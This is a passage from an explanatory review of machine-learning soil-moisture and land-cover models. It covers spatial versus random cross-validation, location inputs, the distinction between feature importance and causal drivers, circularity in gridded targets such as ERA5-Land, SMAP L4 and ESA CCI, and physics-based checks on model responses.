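Spatial selection improved land cover accuracy only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.56, and even that gain may be slightly overstated because the researchers used the same blocks to choose the inputs and score the result. The maps are better evidence that selection helped. The random forest with all the inputs mapped a straight boundary between beech and grassland where the aerial image shows none. It also mapped a round patch of Douglas fir on the highest ground and classified some low-lying fields as water. The straight lines disappeared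 after spatial selection. The two models had almost the same spatial accuracy but produced very different maps, and would have given very different importance charts.

The leaf-area results also show that a spatial $R^2$ depends on how researchers calculate it. The value of 0.58 comes from pooling the predictions for all 11 clusters. When Meyer and colleagues calculated $R^2$ within each cluster and averaged the results, it was only 0.07, because leaf area varies little within a cluster. They consider the pooled figure more reliable, but a reader comparing two papers needs to know which one each reports.

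### Forest biomass in central Africa

Removing coordinates is not always enough. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest to predict the above-ground biomass of central African forests. The target values came from logging inventories of 11.8 million trees, averaged over one-kilometre squares. The model's 36 inputs described climate, terrain, soil type and the light reflected by vegetation, and did not include coordinates.

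With random cross-validation, the model had an $R^2$ of 0.53 and a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or 19%. The variogram showed that biomass was autocorrelated over about 120 kilometres, so most test squares had nearby squares with similar biomass in the training data. Leaving out whole clusters of squares, with each cluster up to 150 kilometres across, lowered $R^2$ to 0.14 and raised the error to 77.5 tonnes, compared with 82 tonnes for always predicting the average.

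They also tested the model on 1,000 single squares, removing all training squares within a given distance of each test square. $R^2$ was 0.50 with no exclusion, about 0.15 with a 50-kilometre exclusion and close to zero beyond 100 kilometres. A random forest with only latitude and longitude as inputs did about as well at every distance.

To see how the original model could have relied on location, the researchers trained another model to predict each square's coordinates from the 36 inputs, and its error was about 25 kilometres. A combination of climate averages can locate a place approximately, even though no single average can. Removing latitude and longitude from a soil-moisture model may therefore change very little if the model keeps twenty climate variables that vary smoothly across space. The importance chart would look more physical, though, because it would list rainfall and temperature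 instead of coordinates.

Ploton and colleagues found a similar result in a published global map of nematodes, which are microscopic soil worms. The original model used 73 inputs and reported an $R^2$ of 0.86, while a model with only coordinates as inputs reached 0.80. The high score therefore isn't evidence that the 73 inputs reveal what controls nematode numbers. Climate and soil could still affect nematodes, because the coordinates may stand in for them.

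### The case against spatial cross-validation

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reject the idea that test sites must be far from training sites. They define a map's accuracy as its average error over every cell, so if many cells are near training sites, the estimate should include test sites near them too. They think the best method is to visit new sites chosen by probability sampling, in which every cell has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The resulting estimate is unbiased however strong the autocorrelation is.

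They tested the alternatives on an existing biomass map covering 928 by 1,642 kilometres of the Amazon basin, which they treated as the truth. They drew 500 training cells, trained a random forest on 28 inputs, compared its estimated error with its true error over the whole map, and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling designs:

| Training sites | Random cross-validation | Spatial cross-validation | New random test sites |
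|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly spaced | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |
| Random | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |
| Clustered | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |

With 500 random sites in an area of this size, a typical map cell is about 28 kilometres from the nearest site. The strictest spatial test excluded all training sites within 350 kilometres, so it measured prediction error at distances that hardly ever occur when making the map. Leaving out a whole region can also remove its climate from the training data, which forces the model to extrapolate.

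This is a convincing objection to using spatial cross-validation automatically, but it doesn't show that the importance scores are reliable. A map made by interpolating between nearby samples can be very accurate, and probability sampling would correctly confirm its accuracy, even if the model had learned nothing about what controls biomass. Ploton and colleagues acknowledge that earlier biomass maps may not be wrong, but they think the maps are no better than interpolation.

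Wadoux and colleagues also object that the African study measured map accuracy, not how strongly biomass depends on the inputs. That seems only partly right, because the comparison with a coordinates-only model gives some evidence of what the other inputs contributed. The African team's distance test also included a safeguard against extrapolation, so unfamiliar climates are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

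The two studies disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. The African inventories came from logging concessions, which formed dense clusters separated by large unsampled areas. Wadoux and colleagues agree that random cross-validation is too optimistic for clustered data, although in their experiment the estimates from spatial cross-validation were further from the true accuracy.

### When location inputs help

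In *Random forests with spatial proxies for environmental modelling* (2024), Milà, Ludwig and colleagues tested when researchers should include location inputs. They simulated maps with known values and trained 12,800 random forests, varying the sampling pattern, the range of the autocorrelation and whether important inputs were missing. Some forests received only environmental inputs, while others also received coordinates, distances to fixed points, or distances to every training site.

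Location inputs never helped in a new region. A tree's predictions stay constant beyond its training data, so places east of the sampled region get the predictions for its eastern edge. Within the sampled region, location inputs helped when the sites were regularly or randomly spaced and the other inputs left strongly autocorrelated errors. With clustered sites, they were usually neutral or harmful. Models with location inputs tended to score better in random cross-validation even when those inputs increased the true error.

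Two real cases from Spain show the contrast between well-spread and clustered stations. The 195 temperature stations were well spread across the country, and adding coordinates to a random forest that used only elevation raised its $R^2$ from 0.51 to 0.90. The 124 stations for fine-particle air pollution were clustered. Adding the distances to every station to a random forest that used only the density of main roads raised its $R^2$ from 0.13 to 0.44 with random cross-validation. When the distances between test and training stations matched those between the rest of the map and the stations, the two models scored only 0.02 and 0.01. The station distances still accounted for 95% of the total importance in the second model.

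Location inputs make an explanation harder to interpret even when they improve predictions. In Spain, latitude stands in for sunshine and other influences on air temperature that the model didn't receive. When Milà and colleagues added coordinates to the temperature model with a full set of environmental inputs, $R^2$ rose only from 0.92 to 0.93, but the coordinates took 19% of the importance, some of it presumably from inputs with a physical meaning. For a study of processes, such a small gain in accuracy isn't worth the loss of interpretability.

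An alternative is to model the autocorrelation separately from the inputs. Milà and colleagues also tried RF-GLS, a modified random forest that accounts for dependence between nearby sites and interpolates the remaining errors. It matched or outperformed the best ordinary forest in every simulated setting.

### Matching the test to the purpose

The choice between random and spatial cross-validation depends on where the training sites are and what the model is for. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) focuses mainly on whether the model will predict within the observed area or beyond it. Random folds may be enough if the model will predict only within an evenly sampled area.

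For cases in between, the distance-matched test used in Spain, called nearest-neighbour distance matching, sets the difficulty from the map itself:

1. For every cell of the map, measure the distance to the nearest training site.
2. Divide the training sites into folds.
3. For every site, measure the distance to the nearest site in a different fold.
4. Choose the division that makes the second set of distances most like the first.

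Distance matching keeps neighbouring sites in the same fold when the sites are clustered, and gives much the same folds as a random split when they are well spread, as it did for the Spanish temperature stations. It matches only geographic distances, so it doesn't guarantee that the test sites have the same mixture of soils and climates as the mapped area.

Another approach is to keep the test sites but weight them in cross-validation so that they better represent the predictions a map requires, as Brenning and Suesse (2026) propose in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*. Suppose a soil-moisture model has a root-mean-square error of 0.03 m³/m³ near stations and 0.08 far from them. If 90% of the tests but only 40% of the map cells are near stations, the unweighted error is 0.038. Weighting the tests to match the map gives 0.065.

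Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, call for evaluation that adapts to the prediction area in this way. Meyer was also the lead author of the 2018 and 2019 studies that recommended spatial cross-validation, so the field seems to be moving away from a single rule. The evidence so far supports roughly the following choices:

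| Purpose | Suitable test | Location inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fill gaps between well-spread sites | Random folds or new random sites | Can help if other inputs are missing |
| Map an area from clustered sites | Distance matching or weighting | Usually neutral or harmful |
| Predict a new region | Leave out whole regions | Harmful |
| Forecast later years at known sites | Leave out the latest years | Can help, because the sites are known |
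| Learn which processes matter | Leave out regions, and compare with a coordinates-only model | Best left out |

When validation leaves out whole regions, researchers should also calculate the importance scores on those regions. Shuffling an input's values within a single region understates the importance of inputs that vary little there, such as clay content. Pooling the predictions for all the left-out regions and shuffling values between regions avoids this, but it can create combinations of climate and soil that don't exist anywhere.

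### Checking where a model applies and where it errs

A good average score can hide places that are unlike the model's training data. *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning* (Nowosad, Bonannella and colleagues, 2026, *Erdkunde*) reviews the field's problems under six themes: validation, assessment, uncertainty, algorithms, software and reporting. In a summary of the paper on the blog *Thinking in spatial patterns*, Nowosad recommends that researchers identify the areas where a model doesn't apply, and mask them or at least mark them clearly. He also recommends mapping the errors instead of relying on one global score.

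The area of applicability, which Meyer and Pebesma introduced in 2021, is the part of a map where the inputs are similar enough to the training data. For each cell, a researcher calculates a dissimilarity index:

$$DI = \frac{d_{\min}}{\bar d}$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the distance from the cell's inputs to those of the most similar training record, and $\bar d$ is the average distance between training records. These distances measure differences in inputs such as rainfall and clay content, not kilometres, and give more weight to inputs that matter more to the model. The cell is outside the area of applicability if its index is above a threshold based on the dissimilarity between training records in different folds. If the training soils have either 10–15% or 40–45% clay, a field with 27% is inside the overall range but may still be outside the area of applicability.

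A prediction inside the area can still be inaccurate. In the Spanish pollution study, the model that used only road density had more than 98% of the country inside its area, yet its $R^2$ was 0.02 in the distance-matched test. The area shows where the cross-validation error should apply, even if that error is large. The method also takes its weights from the model's importance scores, so if random splits led a researcher to keep an input that merely identifies places, the area's boundary will partly reflect that mistake.

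Researchers often check a model's residuals, the differences between its predictions and the measurements, for spatial autocorrelation. A cluster of positive residuals may mean that the model lacks an input, such as irrigation, that affects the whole district. But a lack of spatial structure in the residuals doesn't show that the model will predict well elsewhere. In the African biomass study, the residuals from random cross-validation showed no spatial structure because the model had already fitted the local pattern, yet the model failed 100 kilometres from its training data.

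Sparse sampling can also hide autocorrelated errors. In *Investigating Moran's I Properties for Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), Nowosad and Meyer simulated 300 maps of 200 by 200 cells and trained a random forest on a sample from each. The error at 150 random test sites was very close to the error over the whole map, but Moran's I of the residuals was much lower at the test sites. Over the whole map, the residuals were autocorrelated in every case.

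The difference comes from the spacing between the compared locations. On the full map, Nowosad and Meyer compared each cell with the eight cells touching it. At the test sites, they compared each site with its eight nearest neighbours, the furthest of which would typically be about 26 cells away. When the simulated patterns faded within 10 cells, they were hardly detectable at the test sites. For the same reason, adding sites tends to raise Moran's I even if the model stays the same, so it is not a fair way to compare models tested at different numbers of sites.

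Statistical significance doesn't solve this problem. Oulaid and colleagues report a Moran's I of 0.0063 for one of their soil-moisture models, with a p-value below 0.001, and describe it as significant negative autocorrelation that confirms the absence of clustering. But the value is positive, which makes its significance evidence of clustering, although 0.0063 is so close to zero that the clustering is negligible at the distances they tested. Because the data come from only 15 stations on one farm, the result provides very little evidence about errors between the probes or elsewhere.

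## When an important input is not a cause

The top-ranked input may have no effect on soil moisture, even when the model predicts accurately at new stations and the attribution method describes the model correctly. *Null importance* (2026) separates four ways an input can be relevant. The input may be statistically associated with the target, improve predictions, change a particular model's output, or change the target itself when someone intervenes on the input. Permutation importance measures an input's value for prediction, and SHAP measures its effect on a model's output. Calling an input a "driver" of soil moisture implies that intervening on it would change soil moisture. Feedback, confounding and circular data can each make that claim wrong.

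### Feedback between the soil and the air

The energy that the ground gains from radiation, $R_n$, goes to three places:

$$R_n = \lambda E + H + G$$

Here $\lambda E$ is latent heat, $H$ is the heat that warms the air and $G$ is the heat that warms the ground. Evaporating one millimetre of water a day takes about 28 watts per square metre (W/m²). If $R_n$ averages 150 W/m², moist soil that loses 3.9 mm a day to evaporation uses 110 W/m², leaving 40 to warm the air and the ground. Soil so dry that it loses only 1.1 mm a day leaves about 120. Dry soil therefore gets warmer, and a model can use soil temperature to infer how dry the soil is.

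Temperature also affects soil moisture, because warm ground loses water faster as long as it has water to lose. The European Space Agency's *Product User Guide (PUG)* (2024) for its soil-moisture record places the strongest feedbacks in regions between wet and dry climates, where soil moisture limits evaporation and varies a lot over time.

Temperature and moisture data alone can't show which one affects the other. Suppose both are standardized and normally distributed, with a correlation of −0.8. This could be because dryness warms the soil and temperature has no effect on moisture, or because warmth dries the soil and moisture has no effect on temperature. Both cases produce the same data, and therefore the same model and the same explanation.

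| | Case A: dryness warms the soil | Case B: warmth dries the soil |
|---|---|---|
| Best prediction of moisture from temperature $T$ | $-0.8\,T$ | $-0.8\,T$ |
| $R^2$ | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Attribution to temperature when $T = 2$ | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Change in moisture if someone heats the soil by 2 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Change in temperature if someone wets the soil by 2 | −1.6 | 0 |

Using yesterday's temperature as the input doesn't solve the problem, because soil moisture changes slowly. The persistence score at the Italian irrigation station implies a correlation of about 0.967 between one day's moisture and the next. In case A, yesterday's temperature would then have a correlation of −0.77 with today's moisture, almost as strong as before.

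A more informative test is whether temperature improves a forecast that already includes yesterday's moisture. In case A, temperature would add nothing if the moisture readings were exact. If they were noisy, it would help as a second, indirect reading of moisture. But a low score doesn't rule out an effect. If warmth dries the soil by an extra 0.002 m³/m³ a day, this will hardly matter for tomorrow's forecast, but it adds up to 0.06 m³/m³ over a month.

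Huang and colleagues describe the 2023 study as revealing the "dominant control of soil temperature", based on SHAP values, ICE curves and ALE plots that would look the same in case A as in case B. The two-input plot with latent heat is a weaker physical check than it seems, because latent heat depends on how much water the soil has and so also carries information about the target.

Some of the effect is probably real. Warmth speeds up evaporation, and temperature also determines whether soil water freezes. Electrical probes respond much less to ice than to liquid water, so at a cold station the measured moisture can fall in winter without any water leaving the soil. But the evidence shows only that soil temperature helped the model predict moisture. Calling it a control implies that heating the soil would change its moisture by roughly the amount in the plot, and nobody tested that. Elsewhere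 in the same review, Huang and colleagues warn that studies using explanations to identify "drivers" often confuse correlation with causation.

Garcia Mesa (2025) used SHAP to divide summer temperature extremes at six places in Europe and North Africa among atmospheric circulation, soil-moisture anomalies and rising CO₂. Circulation dominated at all six. Garcia Mesa treated soil moisture as an influence on temperature, whereas the 2023 study treated temperature as an influence on soil moisture. These are two directions of the same feedback, and either is reasonable for prediction. But the researcher chooses the direction before training, so the model can't be evidence for that choice.

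This problem partly applies even to rain, which plainly wets the soil. *Functional data decomposition reveals unexpectedly strong soil moisture-precipitation coupling* (2025), a study of the US Great Plains, describes two opposite effects. Moist soil adds water vapour to the air, which favours rain, while dry soil heats the air and deepens the mixed layer above the ground, which can also help storms form. According to ESA's guide, findings about soil moisture's effect on rain are less consistent than those about its effect on temperature.

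### Season, irrigation and soil type

An input is confounded with the target when something else affects both. *Feature salience* (2026) contrasts confounded inputs with causal inputs, which affect the target, and anti-causal inputs, which the target affects. Machine-learning models generally can't distinguish the three types, because all of them can improve predictions.

The most common confounder is the season. Suppose a site averages 5 °C with soil moisture of 0.30 m³/m³ in winter, and 25 °C with 0.15 m³/m³ in summer, and that temperature has no effect on moisture within either season. A straight line through the two averages falls by 0.0075 m³/m³ per degree. A model that learned this line would predict 0.225 m³/m³ for a mild winter day of 15 °C, when the actual value is 0.30.

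*An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical-Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support* reports the importance of its forecast's inputs under the heading "Driving variables". The mean temperature of the past 24 hours scores 0.0017 m³/m³, slightly more than the daily rainfall total at 0.0015, though the past week's wetness scores higher than either. Temperature's score may partly reflect the time of year rather than an effect of temperature on soil moisture, because the test records run from winter into late spring, when southern Italy warms up and usually dries out.

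Subtracting each variable's normal value for the date removes the average seasonal cycle, but other confounders remain. A spell of high pressure brings clear skies, warmth and no rain, so unusually warm weeks still tend to be dry.

Irrigation is harder to deal with because few datasets record it. It makes crops greener and soil wetter, so a model without irrigation data can attribute the wetness to a satellite vegetation index. If farmers water most in hot weather, irrigation can even reverse the apparent effect of temperature. Soil type can mislead in a similar way. If farmers keep heavy clay as pasture and plough the lighter land, pasture will be wetter than cropland even if the plants make no difference. Including clay content as an input helps, but only as far as the soil map is accurate.

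Adding more inputs can also make importance scores misleading. If warmth dries the soil by increasing evaporation, a model that receives evaporation as an input may make little use of temperature, and temperature's score will fall even though its effect is real. *FADO* (2026) gives a general example from simulated data, in which an input had low TreeSHAP importance in a boosted tree model although manipulating it would have changed the target greatly. Last month's rain may likewise score low, despite its real effect, in a model that already receives today's soil moisture.

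### When the target is computed from the inputs

*Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (2026) points out that nobody observes real soil moisture on a model's grid. Studies of whole countries therefore rely on gridded products, and the three most common all use a land model to some extent.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) describes ERA5-Land as a replay of the land component of its ERA5 reanalysis. A land model called H-TESSEL calculates soil moisture from ERA5 weather in a single run. It does not correct the result with soil-moisture observations, so observations influence it only through the weather. ECMWF lists wind, surface pressure, snowfall, and downward solar and thermal radiation among the forcing fields, and also names air temperature and humidity as inputs that control the simulated land fields.

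The network for China took both its weather inputs and its target from ERA5-Land, so a perfectly faithful explanation of it would largely describe H-TESSEL, ERA5-Land's land model. If H-TESSEL drains clay too quickly, the network will reproduce that error. If a land model leaves out irrigation, no explanation of a network trained on its output can reveal that irrigation wets the soil.

Soil temperature is a special case because H-TESSEL calculates it together with soil moisture. A network that predicts ERA5-Land moisture from ERA5-Land soil temperature relates two outputs of the same equations.

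**SMAP Level 4.** NSIDC's *SMAP L4 Global 3-hourly 9 km EASE-Grid Surface and Root Zone Soil* is the US National Snow and Ice Data Center's page for the current version of this product. The values come from NASA's Catchment land model, which NASA drives with observation-based weather, including rain. The satellite then corrects the model:

1. The land model predicts soil moisture and temperature.
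2. A second model converts these into the microwave signal that the satellite should see, called the brightness temperature.
3. An ensemble Kalman filter compares this with the real signal and adjusts the soil moisture, by an amount that depends on the estimated errors of both.

In simplified form, the adjustment is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{model}} + K\,(T_{b,\text{observed}} - T_{b,\text{predicted}})$$

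Suppose the model predicts soil moisture of 0.20 m³/m³ and a brightness temperature of 250 kelvin, the satellite measures 246 kelvin, and $K$ is −0.005 m³/m³ per kelvin. The soil moisture estimate rises to 0.22 m³/m³, because wetter soil gives off a weaker signal.

The satellite therefore contributes information, but much of the result comes from the weather data. Outside North America and the high latitudes, version 8 takes its precipitation observations from IMERG, a NASA satellite rainfall product. A network that receives IMERG rain as an input in those regions is getting some of the same data that went into its target. Soil temperature also overlaps with the target. *SMAP L4 Global 3-hourly 9 km EASE-Grid Surface and Root Zone Soil*, the notes on the previous version by Reichle, De Lannoy and colleagues (2022), states that both simulated moisture and simulated temperature go into the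 predicted brightness temperature.

**ESA CCI.** The soil-moisture record from ESA's Climate Change Initiative merges retrievals from many satellites since 1978. There are three main versions. ACTIVE uses radar-type instruments, PASSIVE uses instruments that record natural microwaves, and COMBINED uses both. According to ESA, COMBINED first rescales every satellite's values to the climatology of a land model. In the simplest form of this matching, a satellite value $\theta_s$ becomes

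$$\theta' = \mu_m + \frac{\sigma_m}{\sigma_s}\,(\theta_s - \mu_s)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation at that place, for the model ($m$) and the satellite ($s$). Take a satellite series with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a land model with 0.30 and 0.03. A satellite reading of 0.25, two standard deviations above the mean, becomes 0.36.

The satellites still determine when a place is wetter or drier than usual, but the land model determines how wet it is on average and how much it varies. An explanation of why one region is wetter than another may therefore mostly recover the land model's soil map and climate, while an explanation of why this July was dry is fairly independent of the land model. ESA (2026) describes the newer version 9.2 as extending this record in time.

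| Product | Where the values come from | Overlap with common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5-Land | Land model driven by ERA5 weather | Rain, snow, radiation, wind, air temperature, humidity, soil and vegetation type |
| SMAP Level 4 | Land model driven by weather, then corrected by satellite | Rain and other weather, soil temperature, SMAP brightness temperature |
| ESA CCI COMBINED | Satellite retrievals rescaled to a land model | The land model's averages and variability; satellite microwave data |

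Researchers can reduce the overlap by training on ground sensors, on ACTIVE or PASSIVE, or on ESA's experimental "model-independent" version, which uses a satellite as the reference instead of a land model. None of these is fully independent of the usual inputs. For example, retrievals from natural microwaves must be corrected for temperature, so the PASSIVE data can contain some temperature information.

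The connection can also be hard to see from a product's name. ESA builds its gap-filled record from COMBINED, so the record keeps the land model's averages, even though the gap-filling itself uses no model or other variables. *Fusing ERA5-Land and SMAP L4 for an improved global soil moisture product* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) merges two products that both depend on land models driven by weather. The merged record may well be more accurate than either one, but a network trained on it can't independently confirm a finding from ERA5-Land.

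### What would support a causal claim

The most direct test is to change the supposed cause and leave everything else alone. In a land model, a researcher can raise the soil temperature by two degrees, keep the rain the same and see how much the moisture changes. This separates case A from case B. But the result only shows how that model behaves, so it is more convincing if several differently built models agree. ERA5-Land runs without a connected atmosphere, so its soil can't warm the air, and an experiment with the same set-up would miss half of the feedback. A model that couples the land and atmosphere includes both halves but takes far more computation.

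A field experiment doesn't depend on a model. A team could bury heating cables in a random half of its plots and compare soil moisture in the heated and unheated plots over a summer. Random assignment deals with confounding by soil type and irrigation, because neither can influence which plots get the heat. The main limitation is scale, since a few heated plots don't change the weather above them. Huang and colleagues suggest testing hypotheses from explanations with existing types of experiment, such as free-air CO₂ enrichment, in which researchers raise the CO₂ around plants growing in the open.

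Where experiments are impossible, causal-discovery methods look for cause and effect in observational records. *Toward Artificial Intelligence Enabled Earth System Coupling* (2026), a review, highlights an algorithm for time series called PCMCI. It works in two stages:

1. For each variable, find the earlier values of all the variables that still help predict it once the others are known. These are its candidate causes.
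2. Test each possible link, such as yesterday's temperature to today's moisture, while holding constant the candidate causes of both.

The second stage is stricter than the usual importance score because it doesn't count information in temperature that came from earlier moisture. But the result depends on strong assumptions. The data must include all common causes, and the relationships must stay the same over the record. The basic version also assumes that no effect happens within a single time step, though a later version, PCMCI+, allows for such effects. Daily soil data can easily violate all three assumptions, because irrigation is usually missing, the effect of temperature changes between wet and dry seasons, and the ground can warm up within hours of drying.

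*Functional data decomposition reveals unexpectedly strong soil moisture-precipitation coupling* adds the objection that causal inference may isolate the direct link between soil moisture and rain but ignores effects that arise only when several variables act together. Importance scores include these interactions but can't show what caused what, which is a reason to combine the two methods.

FADO is designed to estimate the effects of interventions directly. Its developers simulated many datasets from known causal processes, calculated the effect of changing each input, and trained a transformer to predict those effects from the data table alone. The method is quick to apply to a new dataset, but it assumes the new data resemble the simulations. Data from a soil with feedbacks and unrecorded irrigation may not resemble them.

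*Toward Artificial Intelligence Enabled Earth System Coupling* also describes a 2023 land-surface study in which researchers trained a neural network to predict precipitation from ERA5 fields, then used causal attribution techniques to estimate how soil moisture influences rain. The estimated influence varied between regions and seasons, in patterns that complemented theory and earlier modelling.

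This clearly improves on reading causes from a SHAP chart, because the study was designed to isolate one effect. The soil moisture effect that such a network estimates is causal only if the other inputs account for everything that influences both soil moisture and later rain, such as the weather system already passing over. Even if they do, ERA5's precipitation comes from short forecasts by a weather model, so the network may have learned how strongly that model couples rain to the soil. Repeating the analysis with rain-gauge or radar data would help show whether the coupling is similar in the real atmosphere.

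The same approach works for soil-moisture targets. If temperature has a similar effect in networks trained on ground probes, on ACTIVE and on ERA5-Land, no single land model can be responsible for it. This agreement addresses only the problem of circular data. Feedback and confounding could still produce it, because in all three records dry soil warms the ground and the seasons have an effect.

### Attribution as a source of hypotheses

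The best argument for attribution is that scientists need hypotheses to test, and attribution can suggest them in minutes, while a field experiment takes years. Huang and colleagues describe two ways to connect explanations with causes. Researchers can use explanations to generate hypotheses and test these by experiment, or they can build a causal model first and derive the explanations from it. They note that many studies that look for drivers implicitly take the first approach, but that robust validation is still missing.

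I find this defence persuasive when the hypothesis is specific enough that an experiment could disprove it. "Soil temperature controls soil moisture" is too vague. A team with heating cables could test a more specific prediction, such as "At the same moisture and sunshine, plots two degrees warmer will dry faster in May but not in August, when little water is left." Attributions are a good source of such details because they vary by place and date.

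Many uses of a forecast don't require knowing the cause. An irrigation system can rely on temperature as a sign of dry soil as long as the two remain correlated. If the farm starts to water at different times, or the climate shifts, the correlation may no longer hold, which would make the forecasts worse. Anyone who wants to know how a change in temperature or land use would affect the soil needs to know the causal relationship from the start.

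A high rank is a reasonable cue to study an input further. Some low-scoring inputs also have large effects, as in the FADO example, so a low rank is a poor reason to drop an input. Researchers who test only the top-ranked inputs will miss these cases, so the candidates should also include processes that should matter according to soil physics.

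## Checking explanations against physics

Researchers can use soil physics to work out which inputs should affect soil moisture, and the direction, size and timing of each effect. They can then test whether a trained model responds in the same way. These tests catch faults that accuracy scores miss, but a model can pass many of them for the wrong reasons, and the physics behind the tests is sometimes wrong.

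### How soil should respond to the weather

The sign of a response is the easiest thing to check. Extra rain should make the soil wetter, or leave it unchanged if it is already saturated. Extra warmth should usually dry it, although a thaw can raise the moisture that an electrical probe measures.

The shape of the response takes more work. When the soil is wet, the weather determines how fast water evaporates. Below a critical moisture $\theta_c$, the soil can no longer supply water that fast, and evaporation declines until it stops near the wilting point $\theta_w$, where plants can't draw any more water. A common simplification is

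$$E = E_{\max}\,\frac{\theta-\theta_w}{\theta_c-\theta_w} \qquad \text{for } \theta_w < \theta < \theta_c$$

where $E_{\max}$ is the evaporation that the weather could cause if water were plentiful. Above $\theta_c$, evaporation equals $E_{\max}$.

*An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical-Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support* reports a wilting point of 0.159 m³/m³ and a field capacity (the moisture left after excess water drains away) of 0.283 m³/m³ for the Italian irrigation station. If we assume a critical moisture of 0.22, a hot spell that raises $E_{\max}$ by 1 mm a day should dry a 300 mm layer of soil by an extra 0.0033 m³/m³ a day when its moisture is above 0.22, by half as much at 0.19, and not at all at 0.159. A single temperature curve averaged over the year would hide this pattern, so researchers need separate curves for wet and dry soil.

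The expected values are uncertain. The 0.159 is the level below which 5% of the station's readings fell, while an estimate from the soil's texture gave about 0.12. With the lower figure, soil at 0.19 should dry by 0.0023 a day instead of 0.0017. This check can therefore detect a model that predicts very dry soil will dry as fast as wet soil, but not one whose drying rate is wrong by a third.

Timing is a useful check for models that predict several depths. Rain normally reaches a probe at 5 centimetres before one at 50. *Interpretable soil moisture prediction with a knowledge-guided deep learning approach* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one exception, in which water can run down wormholes and bypass a layer, so that a deep probe follows the surface more closely than it follows the probe just above it. *Soil Moisture Memory (SMM) and Its Importance in Land Surface Modeling* lists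 such flow among the processes that land models lack. A network trained on data from real probes could therefore be right about such a site when a land model is wrong.

Water balance limits the size of the response. If rain increases by $\Delta P$, the extra water in all the layers together can't exceed it:

$$\sum_i Z_i\,\Delta\theta_i \le \Delta P$$

Suppose a model predicts that an extra 10 mm of rain raises moisture by 0.04 in the top 100 mm of soil, 0.02 in the next 200 mm and 0.005 in the 700 mm below. These gains amount to 4, 4 and 3.5 mm of water, or 11.5 mm in total, which is 1.5 mm more than the rain supplied. Each gain looks reasonable by itself, so an effect plot for one depth would not reveal the problem. At the foot of a slope, though, a gain of more than 10 mm could be real, because rain that fell uphill can also flow there.

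### Adding rain and warming the air

To run these checks on a model, researchers change its inputs and compare the predictions:

1. Choose real records that cover different seasons and both wet and dry soil.
2. Make a physically possible change, such as an extra 10 mm of rain on one day.
3. Run the model on the original and altered records.
4. Subtract the first prediction from the second, for every depth and for each following day.
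5. Repeat with other amounts, and compare the differences with the expected sign, shape, timing and water balance.

Researchers can change a model's inputs and observe how its predictions respond. This test doesn't use an attribution method, so the result can't be unfaithful to the model, but it covers only the changes the researcher tried.

The second step is difficult because, as Higgs and colleagues warn, researchers generally can't change one weather input alone without breaking the physical balance between them. Suppose the air is at 20 °C, with a relative humidity of 60% and a vapour pressure deficit (VPD) of 0.94 kPa. If a researcher raises the temperature to 22 °C and leaves the other two values alone, the combination is physically impossible. If the researcher holds the water vapour constant, VPD should rise to 1.24 kPa and relative humidity should fall to 53%. If they hold relative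 humidity constant instead, VPD should rise only to 1.06 kPa. Both are legitimate tests, but the soil should dry more in the first.

Past soil moisture causes a similar problem. If a day-ahead model receives today's moisture, adding 10 mm to last week's rain creates a record with more rain but no wetter soil, so the model may rightly predict almost no change. If the model takes forecast rain as an input, researchers can avoid this by adding the rain to the forecast period instead. Otherwise, they can start the model before the extra rain and feed its own predictions back in place of the later moisture readings.

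Explanations can also suggest which input changes to try. Higgs and colleagues give the example of a forecast whose gradients highlight a low-pressure system. Researchers can deepen the low and see whether the model predicts stronger winds in the right place.

Passing the sign check is weak evidence, because nearly any accurate model will predict wetter soil after rain. It also does little to establish causes, since the test changes the model's input and not the weather. The checks on shape and water balance are harder to pass by accident, because a learned association would not necessarily weaken at the right moisture level or conserve water.

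### When an explanation looks right

Many researchers skip these tests and judge the explanation by eye, which works badly when the method can produce several explanations. Suppose an unfaithful attribution ranks the expected input first one time in four. Someone who tries six combinations of method and baseline has an 82% chance of getting at least one that looks right, if the results are independent. Real methods share assumptions, so the true chance is probably lower, but if a paper shows only the convincing chart, readers can't tell how many combinations were tried.

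Experts also tend to investigate results that surprise them and accept those they expect. For example, one team rejected its network's link between warm soil and wet soil as contrary to the facts, while Huang and colleagues accepted soil temperature's top rank in another model as consistent with thermodynamics. Neither team based its judgement on a test that could rule out other explanations.

Researchers' expectations can affect even formal scores. When Huang and colleagues describe Bommer and colleagues' tests on climate networks, they favour the method whose map was "consistent with knowledge" and most clearly highlighted the North Atlantic. The localization score in those tests compares each map with a region that the researchers chose. Huang and colleagues relabel it "Human subject evaluation", although no panel of people judged the maps. They also cite a count, covering all fields,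 of how developers evaluate explanation methods. It found that 58% of evaluations used quantitative measures, 33% relied on anecdotal evidence and 22% involved people. These categories overlap, and a quantitative score can still reflect an expert's expectations if it measures agreement with the expert's guess.

One precaution that takes little effort is to write down the expected sign, shape and timing of each input's effect before computing any explanation. Another is to mix the real attribution maps with maps from a network with scrambled weights and ask colleagues to pick out the real ones. If they can't, the plausibility of the real maps is very weak evidence that they are accurate.

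Odd explanations should be checked as carefully as plausible ones. Changing an input and measuring how the model's prediction responds shows whether the explanation method is at fault. If the model itself behaves oddly, the cause may be a mislabelled sensor, a missing input such as irrigation, or a chance pattern in the training data. Retraining on other stations or another soil-moisture product will expose many of these faults.

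Sometimes the standard physics is wrong. Soil physicists use the Richards equation to describe how water moves through soil:

$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial}{\partial z}\left[K\left(\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial z}+1\right)\right]$$

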